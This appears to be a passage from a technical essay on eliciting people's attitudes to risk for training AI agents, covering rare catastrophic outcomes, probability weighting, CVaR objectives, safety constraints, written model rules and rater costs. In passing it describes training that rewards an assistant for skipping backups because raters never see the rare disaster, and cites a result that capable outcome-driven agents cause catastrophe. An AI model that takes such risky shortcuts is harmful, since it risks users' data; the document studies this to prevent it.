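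Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that tools offer a menu of settings with clear track records, like the one the brokerage Charles Schwab offers investors. In Schwab's hypothetical figures for 1970–2014, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14.0%, and to $892,028 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. An agent could also fall between a pure proxy and a fixed tool. It could copy its user within limits, so that a reckless driver's car wouldn't drive recklessly, or become more cautious as the stakes rise.

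Whether the agent is treated as a proxy for its user or as a tool determines what feedback the developer needs. A proxy requires each user's own thresholds, preferably measured on decisions like those the agent will make for that user. For a tool, a panel of raters can value the outcomes, and the developer can then apply the true odds. Correcting for probability weighting and loss aversion is also easier to defend for a tool, since a proxy is supposed to be as cautious as its user.

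Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whom an agent acts for, which she calls the moral proxy problem. The agent might act for the individual user, or for a designer or regulator who controls many agents at once. In one of her cases, an automated rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer is choosing for every rescue the system will handle. Over 1,000 independent rescues, the sure option saves 1,000 people and the gamble saves about 1,500, with practically no chance of saving fewer than 1,000. Thoma concludes that agents acting for designers or regulators should be risk neutral, meaning they should choose the option with the best average result.

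A smaller advantage takes more rescues to become nearly certain. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three, which is still slightly better on average. After 1,000 rescues, there is about a one-in-three chance that this gamble would have saved fewer people than the sure option, and its advantage would become nearly certain only after tens of thousands. This also requires the rescues to be independent. Copies of an AI agent often run on the same model, so if it misreads the folders of one backup program, thousands of users could lose their work on the same day.

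Suppose users would pay $5 to have a leftover folder deleted and $45 to avoid losing a folder that holds an afternoon's work. To maximize expected value, the assistant should delete any folder that is at least 90% likely to be a leftover. But when it asks permission, these users refuse to let it delete a folder that is less than 95% likely to be one. If 1,000 folders are each 92% likely to be leftovers, deleting them all brings, on average, $4,600 of benefit and $3,600 of loss. A risk-neutral assistant would delete them, but an assistant that acts as the users' proxy would follow their 95% threshold and keep them.

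Thoma notes that people who want users to control such settings argue that reasonable people disagree about risk and that a compulsory setting is paternalistic. She also thinks it may be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that they didn't control and that make sense only in aggregate. Both points favour the proxy here, because the user owns the folder and is the only one who bears the loss. They are much weaker for a self-driving car, whose passenger would be choosing how much risk to impose on everyone else on the road.

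## Asking about rare catastrophic outcomes

Suppose an assistant that clears space on people's computers can finish ten minutes sooner by skipping the backup, but once in 10,000 runs this shortcut destroys all of the user's files. If a developer collects feedback on 10,000 finished runs, the chance that none of them ends in disaster is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

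In that case raters see 10,000 runs in which the shortcut saved time and did no harm, and training on their feedback rewards it. Rarer disasters are even easier to miss:

| True rate of disaster | Chance of seeing none in 10,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 |

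Even if a disaster appears, it may barely change the feedback. Comparisons of finished runs record only how often the shortcut ends better, which would be 9,999 times out of 10,000. A disaster also barely lowers the average rating if the scale is short. If the shortcut gets 9 out of 10 when it works and 1 when it causes a disaster, it averages 8.999, which is still higher than the 8 given to a slow clean-up.

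The developer can avoid this by telling raters about the risk instead of waiting for it to show up, but then somebody has to estimate the risk. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a failure caused by one prompt in 100 million. A million test prompts would probably miss it, while ten billion prompts from real users would include about 100 that cause it. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring how close each test came to failure and extrapolating from the highest scores. Schwarzer and Niekum tried this on real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word as the score. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. The method can fail badly when the tests lack a rare kind of input, such as a computer whose backup drive looks like an ordinary folder. They also trained models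 to make the forecasts more accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a password game and a simulated maze with rare traps.

### Described and experienced risks

A rater who reads that a disaster happens once in 10,000 runs may react very differently from one who has watched many safe runs. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents read that figure. Doctors know it too, but have also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure, so parents and doctors may disagree about whether to vaccinate.

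Hertwig and colleagues had 100 students in Haifa choose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others clicked two buttons, each showing a random result from one of the options, until they felt ready to choose. In one problem, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

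The students who sampled typically drew only 15 results per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability. When the rare event was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky option 92% of the time, compared with 50% for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience, but the gap persisted even when the samples were accurate. In choices between a safe option and a risky one, people seemed to weight probabilities differently depending on how they had learned them. So a developer who showed raters a perfectly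 representative set of runs still shouldn't expect the same answers that a written description would produce.

The rarest event in Hertwig and colleagues' experiment had a probability of 2.5%, which is 250 times the 1-in-10,000 risk of our disaster. Almost no rater would encounter the disaster by sampling, so a description is clearly better for raters. But users will learn from experience. After 1,000 shortcuts each, about 90% of them would never have lost anything, and many might complain that backups waste time. Those complaints would be poor evidence that the raters had been too cautious.

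### Telling tiny probabilities apart

Describing a risk also helps only if people respond to its size. When the sums are small compared with her income, someone who maximizes expected utility should pay about five times as much to remove five times the risk. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Statistical Life for Adults and Children*, asked 99 students at the University of East Anglia how much they would pay to remove various risks. Their average answers were:

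| What might happen | Risk of 1 in 10 | Risk of 5 in 10 | Risk of 20 in 1,000 | Risk of 100 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing £75 | £6.21 | £19.55 | £5.17 | £14.49 |
| A stomach bug | £8.57 | £23.96 | £7.61 | £14.81 |
| Temporary blindness | £29.23 | £57.27 | £16.98 | £40.58 |

Making the risk five times as large made the average payment only 1.9 to 3.1 times as large. The students also offered more to avoid a risk of 100 in 1,000 than a risk of 1 in 10, although the two are equal. They had practised with probabilities beforehand, and every question about risk came with a diagram, so diagrams alone don't seem to solve the problem. Balmford and colleagues note that earlier surveys about health risks, including much smaller risks of death, have often found the same weak response to the size of the risk.

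This means how bad the disaster appears depends on the probability in the question. Suppose a rater would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing her files if it saved her ten minutes, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it saved her four. Taken literally, her first answer implies that losing the files is as bad as losing 69 days, and her second implies 278 days. A developer could make the disaster look almost arbitrarily bad by asking about smaller and smaller chances.

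### What one answer implies

Consider just the first answer. The rater accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster to save ten minutes. If utility is proportional to time and the disaster costs $D$ minutes, then under expected utility

$$0.9999 \times 10 = 0.0001 \times D$$

so $D$ is 99,990 minutes, or about 69 days. But with Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses, she treats a chance of 0.0001 as if it were 0.0017, about 17 times too high. The same answer then implies a cost of about 5,700 minutes, or 4 days. If losses also count 2.25 times as much as gains, the cost falls to less than two days.

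Other answers would be just as ambiguous:

| Highest chance she accepts to save ten minutes | Cost of the disaster, read literally | How many times too high the loss formula puts the chance | Cost after correcting for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17 hours | 4 | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 days | 8 | 19 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69 days | 17 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 years | 72 | 96 days |

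If the shortcut's true risk is between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 570, the assistant should make the backup under the literal cost but skip it under the corrected cost.

There is little reason to trust the correction here. Tversky and Kahneman did not ask about probabilities below 1%, so the factors of 17 and 72 come from extending a curve far beyond their data. They also wrote in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. If this rater mostly ignored the risk, the disaster would be worse for her than even 69 days suggests. Changing the question is better than arguing about the correction.

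### Reaching the disaster in steps

One way to avoid tiny probabilities is to link the ten minutes to the disaster through harms of middling size. A rater might give these answers:

- She would accept at most a 4% chance of losing an afternoon's work to save ten minutes.
- Losing an afternoon's work for certain is as bad as a 2% chance of losing a month's work.
- Losing a month's work for certain is as bad as a 10% chance of losing all her files.

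Under expected utility, losing the afternoon is 24 times as bad as saving ten minutes is good, losing the month is 50 times as bad as losing the afternoon, and losing everything is ten times as bad as losing the month. Multiplying these ratios gives 12,000 times ten minutes, or 83 days.

Chaining doesn't remove the distortion, though. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights, the three ratios become about 8.4, 16 and 5.9, and the disaster is rated as equivalent to only 5.5 days. The combined distortion is a factor of 15, almost as large as in the single question. Chaining does let the developer keep every probability in a range that researchers have studied. Chances of about one third would need hardly any correction, but getting from ten minutes to the disaster would then take eight or nine links. Errors also multiply, so if each of three ratios is 30% too high, the final figure is 2.2 times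 the correct one.

Economists use a shorter chain to put a value on preventing a death. Balmford and colleagues describe a version that Carthy and colleagues introduced in 1999, and whose results have informed the figures used by several British government departments. People first say how much they would pay to avoid a non-fatal injury or illness that would otherwise be certain. They then imagine that they will die unless they have one of two treatments. Treatment A carries a small risk of death, $\theta$, and otherwise leaves them with the injury. Treatment B restores full health but carries a higher risk, $\pi$, which varies until the two treatments are equally good. Because both are risky, neither has the extra appeal of certainty. The value of preventing a death is then

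$$\text{payment to avoid the injury} \times \frac{1-\theta}{\pi-\theta}$$

If someone would pay £5,000 to avoid the injury and finds the treatments equally good when their risks are 1 in 1,000 and 11 in 1,000, the multiplier is about 100, which gives a value of about £500,000.

The method can break down if two neighbouring harms in the chain differ too much in severity. When Balmford and colleagues piloted their survey, parents would not trade any risk to their child's life against the mildest health problem, so the researchers dropped that problem. They later compared chains with one and two intermediate steps in a national sample of 996 parents. They found anomalies in the results and concluded that nobody has yet found a robust method. A developer who uses a chain should therefore build a second one through different harms. If one chain gives 83 days and the other 60, the developer at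 least has a rough estimate of the size of the harm.

### Making the risk easier to judge

A risk ladder places an unfamiliar chance among others that the rater can picture. With a fair die, the chance of rolling two sixes in a row is 1 in 36, three is 1 in 216, four is 1 in 1,296 and five is 1 in 7,776. The shortcut's risk is slightly smaller than the chance of five. This assumes the comparison helps the rater judge the chance and doesn't just give her another number. Everyday risks such as car accidents would be more familiar than dice, but raters already have feelings about them. The developer should state every chance with the same denominator, because Balmford and colleagues' students reacted differently to 1 in 10 and 100 in 1,000.

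Asking about a longer period makes the probability larger. An assistant that takes the shortcut ten times a day saves its user about 25 days over a year, but has a 31% chance of destroying her files in that time. A rater who accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk for a single run may well refuse this, although it is the same behaviour repeated. The rater's answer about the year is probably the better guide, because most people can judge a 31% chance more easily than a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the user will face the risk repeatedly. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the user keeps taking the same risk all year.

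If the rater states the highest probability she would accept, the developer can also use it directly as a limit, without estimating how bad the disaster would be. This is reasonable if the question closely matches the decision. But the developer can't tell from a limit for saving ten minutes what limit to set for saving an hour. Expected utility implies that the limit for an hour should be about six times as high, but a rater who barely distinguishes 1 in 10,000 from 6 in 10,000 may give the same answer to both questions. The developer would need to ask about several amounts of time saved.

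### Separating the harm from its chance

A more radical change is to ask raters only how bad the harm is, and to estimate its probability separately. For example, the developer could ask a rater how long she would work to recover lost files. If she says 200 hours, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.2 minutes per run, much less than the ten minutes the shortcut saves.

This removes the probability from the question but, like using prices, assumes that someone's attitude to risk adds nothing to the value of the harm. Answers about serious harms can also vary widely. In a survey of 300 parents by Balmford and colleagues, the median payment to avoid a severe injury with permanent hip pain was £5,000, but the mean was £29,083. A reward model trained on the mean would depend heavily on a few very large answers.

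Raters can do something simpler, which is to say whether a run was safe. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train agents for tasks such as controlling a robot on two kinds of judgment. Raters say which of two stretches of behaviour they prefer, and they separately label each stretch as safe or unsafe. The agent then learns to do what people prefer, subject to a constraint on safety. If the only unsafe event is the loss of all the user's files, a developer could write such a constraint as

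$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(\text{disaster}) \le b$$

A limit avoids having to judge how bad the disaster is, but someone still has to choose $b$, and the limit then applies regardless of the benefit. If $b$ is 1 in 10,000, the assistant may run a risk just below that to save one second, but must refuse a risk just above it even to save a year. Maximizing expected utility with finite utilities would never imply this. A limit on each run would also let the risk build up over thousands of runs, so a limit per user per year makes more sense.

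Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" also don't show how bad an unsafe outcome is. If losing a shopping list counts as unsafe, a limit strict enough to protect someone's thesis will stop the assistant from deleting almost anything.

### Objectives that weight the worst outcomes

Instead of setting a limit, a developer can train the agent to improve its worst results. The most common way is to maximize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result among the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, define it for a random result $X$ as

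$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{b}\left\{\,b-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(b-X,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

Here $b$ acts as the cut-off between the worst cases and the rest. If $\alpha$ is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average.

With $\alpha$ at 1%, the worst runs of the shortcut include every disaster. One in 100 of these runs destroys the files, and the other 99 save ten minutes. If a disaster is as bad as losing about 4 days (5,734 minutes), the average of these runs is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,734, a loss of about 47 minutes. If it is as bad as losing 69 days, the average is a loss of 990 minutes. Making the backup scores zero, which is better in both cases, so the developer no longer has to decide which estimate is right.

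But the developer has to choose $\alpha$ instead. If the disaster means losing 4 days, the shortcut beats the backup whenever $\alpha$ is above 5.7%. People have no more practice choosing $\alpha$ than judging tiny probabilities. Applying CVaR to von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities may also count people's caution twice, because those utilities already reflect how they feel about risk. It makes more sense to apply CVaR to values that people stated without any gamble.

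CVaR doesn't solve the sampling problem either. In 37% of samples of 10,000 runs, the worst 100 runs contain no disaster, so the shortcut still appears to save ten minutes every time.

Ni and Lai study how to learn a policy with a high CVaR from people's comparisons when some of the answers are wrong. Their learner compares each run with a fixed reference run. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they prove that over $K$ runs its total shortfall from the best possible CVaR grows no faster than

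$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\,\alpha}$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and $C$ is the number of comparisons that an adversary has reversed. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. So when an agent pays more attention to its worst results, wrong answers can do much more damage.

The remaining symbol, $\kappa$, is a lower bound on the slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. For Bradley-Terry, the slope is 0.2 when two runs differ by 1 in reward, but only 0.00005 when they differ by 10. Real catastrophes would therefore make the guarantee thousands of times weaker. Everyone prefers an ordinary run to a disaster, so their choices don't show how large the difference in reward is.

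In simulations with 20 reversed answers and $\alpha$ at 20%, Ni and Lai's method had about half the shortfall of a similar method that gave every comparison equal weight. The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people. An $\alpha$ of 20% is also much larger than the probability of a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs.

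Similar objectives exist for language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF, by Chaudhary and colleagues, that averages over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt and then over prompts. This penalizes a model that occasionally gives a terrible answer to a common question, but it gives no extra weight to a rare prompt that always gets a terrible answer, because the average over prompts is an ordinary one.

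*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) modifies methods that train a model to win as many comparisons as possible against other responses, replacing the average win rate with measures such as CVaR. The resulting models won more comparisons on safety, with no statistically significant drop in how often people's preferences favoured them overall. This is encouraging, but a win rate can't fall below 0, so a response that always loses because of a spelling mistake scores the same as one that always loses because it would kill someone. The method therefore still needs information about how severe the harm is.

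### Caution by written rule

AI companies also set their models' level of caution in writing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude models to comply with a genuine instruction from Anthropic to pause or stop an action, even if they disagree, on the grounds that this "null action" is rarely harmful. Stopping usually leaves other options open, unlike deleting someone's only copy of a file. Anthropic also wants Claude to give businesses less benefit of the doubt the more harmful their instructions could be, and to refuse some instructions whatever the reason.

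OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimizing harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. The 2025 version was more specific about mistakes, and told models to control side effects, stay within bounds, and ask questions when an action depends on assumptions about what the user wants (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) likewise expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An assistant that followed this advice would probably check with the user before skipping the backup, even if no one had measured how much she values her files.

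*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to rely on rules about actions. It studies agents that pursue a fixed objective defined only by outcomes, including one learned from human comparisons. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information, so a few thousand questions about gambles wouldn't be enough. The danger comes from the agent's competence, so the same objective can be safe and useful in a less capable agent. The result counts against relying on better estimates of outcomes alone, though it doesn't prove that any particular set of rules is safe.

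Some evidence also suggests that models can learn written principles well. Anthropic found in 2026 that training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in tests very different from the training material. Training only on examples of good behaviour was often not enough. This is a reason to explain to an assistant why it should be careful with people's files, rather than just show it many examples of careful clean-ups.

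Rules are weakest in borderline cases. An assistant can't work out from "Account for foreseeable consequences" whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the files is acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Laidlaw and Russell's result about clear-cut decisions applies to such examples too. Firm rules also replace the trade-offs that millions of users would make with the judgment of a few employees. If a rule requires the assistant to ask permission every time, most users will see hundreds of requests and no disasters, and may start clicking "allow" without reading.

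Rules work well for precautions that take very little time, while answers about gambles are most useful for slower precautions whose value depends on how bad the disaster would be. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per run, preventing the loss of a user's files is worth up to 34 seconds of her time per run if the loss is as bad as losing 4 days, and up to ten minutes if it is as bad as losing 69 days. Moving files to a folder from which she can recover them might take a few seconds, so the developer can simply require it. A confirmation that takes her a minute is worthwhile only on the higher estimate, so it makes sense to pay for a careful chain of questions before deciding whether to require one.

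## Cost, difficulty and quality checks

Nobody seems to have timed people choosing between gambles over AI responses. To estimate the cost, a developer has to start from surveys about health and money, where researchers have asked such questions for decades.

### Time per question

In *Health state utility values for metastatic pancreatic cancer*, 201 people in Japan used the time trade-off to value descriptions of illness. Each description took a median of 94 seconds and about five choices, or roughly 18 seconds per choice. The choices involved years of life instead of probabilities, but they narrowed down the value much as a standard gamble does.

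Actual standard gambles seem to take longer. *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* reports interviews in Lebanon that averaged 27 minutes. Each person valued eight health conditions, so each value took a little over three minutes, counting the rest of the interview. Wakker and Deneffe's experiments took about 20 minutes for seven to ten matches, or two to three minutes each.

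### Refusals and illogical answers

Some people can't or won't answer standard gambles. Flood, Barlow and colleagues (2018), in *What utility scores do mental health service users, healthcare professionals …*, put standard gambles about five mental health scenarios into an online survey. Of the 204 people who opened it, 119 finished. They refused to accept any risk of death in 12% of their answers, and in 22% of those about medication side effects. Most (60%) found the time trade-off easier than the standard gamble.

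*Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* describes a British survey in which interviewers put standard gambles to 836 people. The researchers dropped 225 (27%), most of whom had either not valued the worst condition, which the other values depended on, or given every condition the same value. *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity* (Ock, Lim and colleagues, 2017) describes a South Korean study in which 31% of 407 people valued a more severe liver disease above a milder one at least once in their standard gambles. Only 21% did so when they rated the diseases from 0 to 100, so the gambles probably confused some people who understood the diseases well enough.

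Yet the Lebanese researchers excluded only two of their 126 participants, and nobody called the task very difficult. In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, 97% of 144 young people completed the standard gamble, although 16% needed help. Interviewers don't explain the difference, because the British and Korean surveys used them too. A developer should run a pilot before setting a budget, since the share of unusable answers could be 2% or 30%.

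### Slips in a bisection

People who understand the questions still contradict themselves. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024), 155 people chose between the same pairs of gambles four times. Any two answers from the same person to the same question agreed 80.7% of the time. In a second experiment, with 28 people and 12 repetitions, they agreed 76.0% of the time. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) gives a typical range of 75–85%, citing a 2001 experiment by Hey, although Spicer and colleagues put Hey's average at 89.8%.

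Suppose a rater picks the option she doesn't really prefer with probability $e$, independently each time. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.8$$

which gives an error rate of about 11%. The chance that all five answers in a bisection are right is then $0.887^5$, or 55%. It falls to 47% if repeated answers agree 76% of the time, and rises to 76% if they agree 90% of the time.

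An early slip distorts the estimate more than a late one. If our user, who values B at 0.7, slips on the question about a 50% chance, the developer will conclude that B is worth just under 0.5. A slip on the last question moves the estimate by only 0.03. Fortunately, late slips are more likely. Spicer and colleagues found that people were more consistent when the two gambles differed more in average payoff, so this user should be fairly reliable at 50% and close to guessing at 69% and 72%.

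One remedy is to ask each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ. With an 11% error rate, this takes 11 answers on average and raises the chance of an error-free bisection to 84%. Repetition works less well if the rater is torn, because her repeated answers mostly measure how torn she is. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, found that people changed their answers more when prominent features of the gambles conflicted, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes. Neither difficulty nor mental load explained the changes.

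Another remedy is to give everyone the same fixed list of gambles. A rater's slip then spoils only one answer instead of determining all the later questions, and the developer can prepare everything in advance. But many of the questions will be wasted, because a rater who values B at 0.7 will nearly always refuse a 20% chance of A.

The list also has to be varied. Suppose a prompt has two middling responses, and every question gives them equal chances. The answers can reveal the average of their two utilities but not the difference, however many people reply. Chen and Liu prove more generally that if the gambles aren't varied enough, the error in the estimated utilities may never disappear. If they are, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

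The most efficient remedy is to choose each question adaptively while allowing for mistakes. After our user picks B over a 50% chance of A, ordinary bisection rules out every value below 0.5. If 11% of answers are wrong, a method that allows for mistakes instead assigns an 89% probability to B being worth more than 0.5. It then asks about a 72% chance of A instead of 75%, because B is now equally likely to be worth more or less than 0.72. Later answers can correct an early mistake. At this error rate, each answer gives about half the information of an error-free one, so ten adaptive choices are worth about five perfect ones. This is probably the best way to value a few important responses, but fixed lists are better for comparing raters, who all need to see the same questions.

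### A budget of $10,000

Suppose raters cost $30 an hour. They take 45 seconds to read a response, 30 seconds to choose between two finished responses, and 18 seconds for each gamble once they have read its responses.

| Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 2 min | $1.00 |
| Ordinary comparison with a price | 2 min 10 s | $1.08 |
| One gamble question about three responses | 2 min 33 s | $1.28 |
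| Five gamble choices about three responses | 3 min 45 s | $1.88 |
| Ten gamble choices about three responses | 5 min 15 s | $2.63 |

The estimate here is that asking for a price adds 8% to annotation time. This is the middle of the range in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, which is based on the annotators' own impressions. Annotators making five gamble choices spend more than half their time reading, so it makes sense to ask several questions about the same responses.

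With $10,000, a developer could buy 10,000 ordinary comparisons. Or the developer could spend the money like this:

- $300 to train 40 raters for 15 minutes each
- $2,625 for ten gamble choices about each of 200 prompts, from five raters per prompt
- $120 for 20 check questions per rater, about responses the rater has already read
- $6,955 for 6,955 ordinary comparisons

The gambles therefore cost about 30% as much as the comparisons. A developer who already has millions of comparisons would lose little by forgoing 3,000 more. If the developer later has to discard a quarter of the gamble answers, each usable set of ten costs $3.50 instead of $2.63. Slower raters would raise the cost more. At a minute per gamble choice, the 1,000 sets would cost about $6,100.

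### Five checks

The check questions should distinguish a careless rater from a careful one whose preferences don't fit expected utility.

| Check | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A gamble that is better in every way | A 70% chance of A against a 60% chance of A, with C otherwise | Inattention or a misread question |
| A repeated question | The same choice again, ten questions later | Random error or a near tie |
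| An Allais pair | The two choices between care-home reports | An attitude to risk that expected utility doesn't allow |
| One utility, two formats | B's value by standard gamble and by lottery equivalent | A bias that comes from the format |
| A held-out gamble | A choice that the developer predicts from the rater's other answers | A poor model of the rater's preferences |

A careless rater can fail any of these checks, so the developer should first look at the pairs in which one gamble is obviously better. Spicer and colleagues included three such pairs, showed each of them four times, and dropped the 11 of 166 people who got more than two of the 12 wrong. Someone choosing at random would pass only 2% of the time. Everybody agrees which of two money prizes is better, but raters can disagree about responses, so the developer must first confirm that the rater prefers A to C. Otherwise, a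 rater with unusual tastes will seem not to be paying attention.

High agreement on repeated questions doesn't guarantee that the answers measure a rater's values well. As Spicer and colleagues' first experiment went on, people became more consistent but chose the gamble with the higher average payoff less often. They increasingly picked whichever gamble had the smaller chance of the worst outcome. A rater may likewise settle on a shortcut such as "avoid C", which would make her answers look reliable but reveal little about how much she values B.

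For the Allais pair, the developer should repeat both choices to allow for random error, but even a stable pattern has more than one explanation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's account, in which a person who makes Allais's choices may be unable to rank some of the options, in which case she violates completeness but not independence. Letting raters answer "I can't decide" would help to distinguish violations of completeness from violations of independence.

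If most raters give a higher value in one format than in another, the format causes the difference. In Flood and colleagues' survey, mental health service users valued life with psychosis at 0.50 by standard gamble and 0.24 by time trade-off. Dropping individual raters wouldn't remove a gap like that, so the developer would have to correct the answers or change the format.

The developer needs a realistic accuracy target for predicting choices on the held-out gamble. *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* reports that models of choice between described gambles match people's choices more closely than the people's own repeated choices do. Random error can explain this, since a rater with an 11% error rate agrees with herself 80% of the time, while a model that captured her true preferences would predict 89% of her choices. If her repeated answers agree 80% of the time and the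 developer can predict only 65% of the held-out ones, the model of her preferences is probably wrong. If her repeated answers agree only 60% of the time, the same 65% accuracy may just reflect noise.

Software can also prevent some contradictions. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* describes an online standard gamble that did not let participants accept a gamble and then refuse it at better odds. This keeps the data consistent, but the developer can no longer use these contradictions to spot confused raters. It would be better to record the contradiction and then ask the rater which answer she meant.

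### Excluding raters

Some answers are plainly worthless. In the online survey behind *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, people gave 21% of their answers in five seconds or less, and the researchers kept only 525 of 2,001 respondents for their main analysis. (They handled another 317, who refused to give up any time, separately.)

Confused answers also distort the average. In Ock and colleagues' study, people who contradicted themselves gave nearly the same value to chronic hepatitis B (0.56) and to liver cancer that needs palliative care (0.57). Everyone else valued them at 0.85 and 0.40. The first gamble offered even odds, so the confused participants may have stopped near where they started. Including their answers in the average makes mild and severe diseases look more alike than people think they are.

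People who refuse every gamble are different, because they may mean it. Suppose 80% of raters value B at 0.75 and the other 20% won't give it up even for a 99% chance of A. The average is about 0.80 if the refusals are counted as 0.99, and 0.75 if they are dropped. If two policies break even when B is worth 0.78, dropping the refusals changes which policy the developer chooses.

Excluding everyone who refuses to trade or gamble also changes whose values the model learns. *Impact of caregiver and parenting status on time trade-off and standard gamble utility scores* found that caregivers were generally less willing than other people to give up time or take a gamble. In one study, 23% of caregivers would give up some of their lifespan to avoid a particular condition, compared with 46% of non-caregivers. A developer who excluded the refusers would therefore lose a larger share of caregivers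 than of other people.

Strict consistency rules can be just as harmful. *Time trade-off*, a review of the method, warns that excluding everyone who values a severe condition above a mild one can remove up to half the respondents, some of whom may only be uncertain. In *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states*, 44% of 1,296 people contradicted themselves at least once, but only 6% did so severely.

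*Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States* set its exclusion rule by starting with respondents whose answers had no problems, relaxing the criteria step by step, and keeping the largest sample whose values didn't differ systematically from those of the original group. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it treats the most consistent people's values as correct. If less educated raters made more mistakes and also had different values, the procedure would tend to exclude them.

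It seems safest to exclude raters only for failing to choose obviously better gambles or for answering faster than anyone could read, and to set both rules before seeing the data. The developer can record a refusal as "above 99%" instead of deleting it. Raters who show the Allais pattern should be kept, because excluding them would make expected utility look more accurate than it is. The developer should also check whether the choice of policy changes when the excluded raters are included.

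### A small set of gambles beside many comparisons

The budget above covers utility measurements for only 200 prompts and relies on comparisons for the rest. The developer therefore has to learn how scores from comparisons correspond to utilities. Suppose the reward model typically scores middling medical answers halfway between the worst and the best, while raters' choices between gambles imply a utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The developer can then use this difference to correct the scores for other medical prompts.

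This assumes that the same correction applies to all of those prompts. The correction probably differs between kinds of prompt, since comparisons can make a spelling mistake look as serious as dangerous advice. The 200 prompts should therefore cover several categories, with some questions that link one category to another. Researchers can test whether the correction carries over by setting aside a quarter of the prompts and predicting their gamble answers, and if it doesn't, collecting more comparisons won't help.

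### Language models as raters

A language model can answer thousands of gamble questions for very little money, and models' answers are often more consistent than people's. *Utility Engineering* collected the preferences of 23 models over 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. In more capable models, the utility given to a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

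*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Models that reason in writing before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that don't, and the latter often failed even basic requirements. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model that the paper examined more closely, took a gamble over money almost exactly when the average payoff was higher than the sure amount. It showed almost no probability weighting and little loss aversion.

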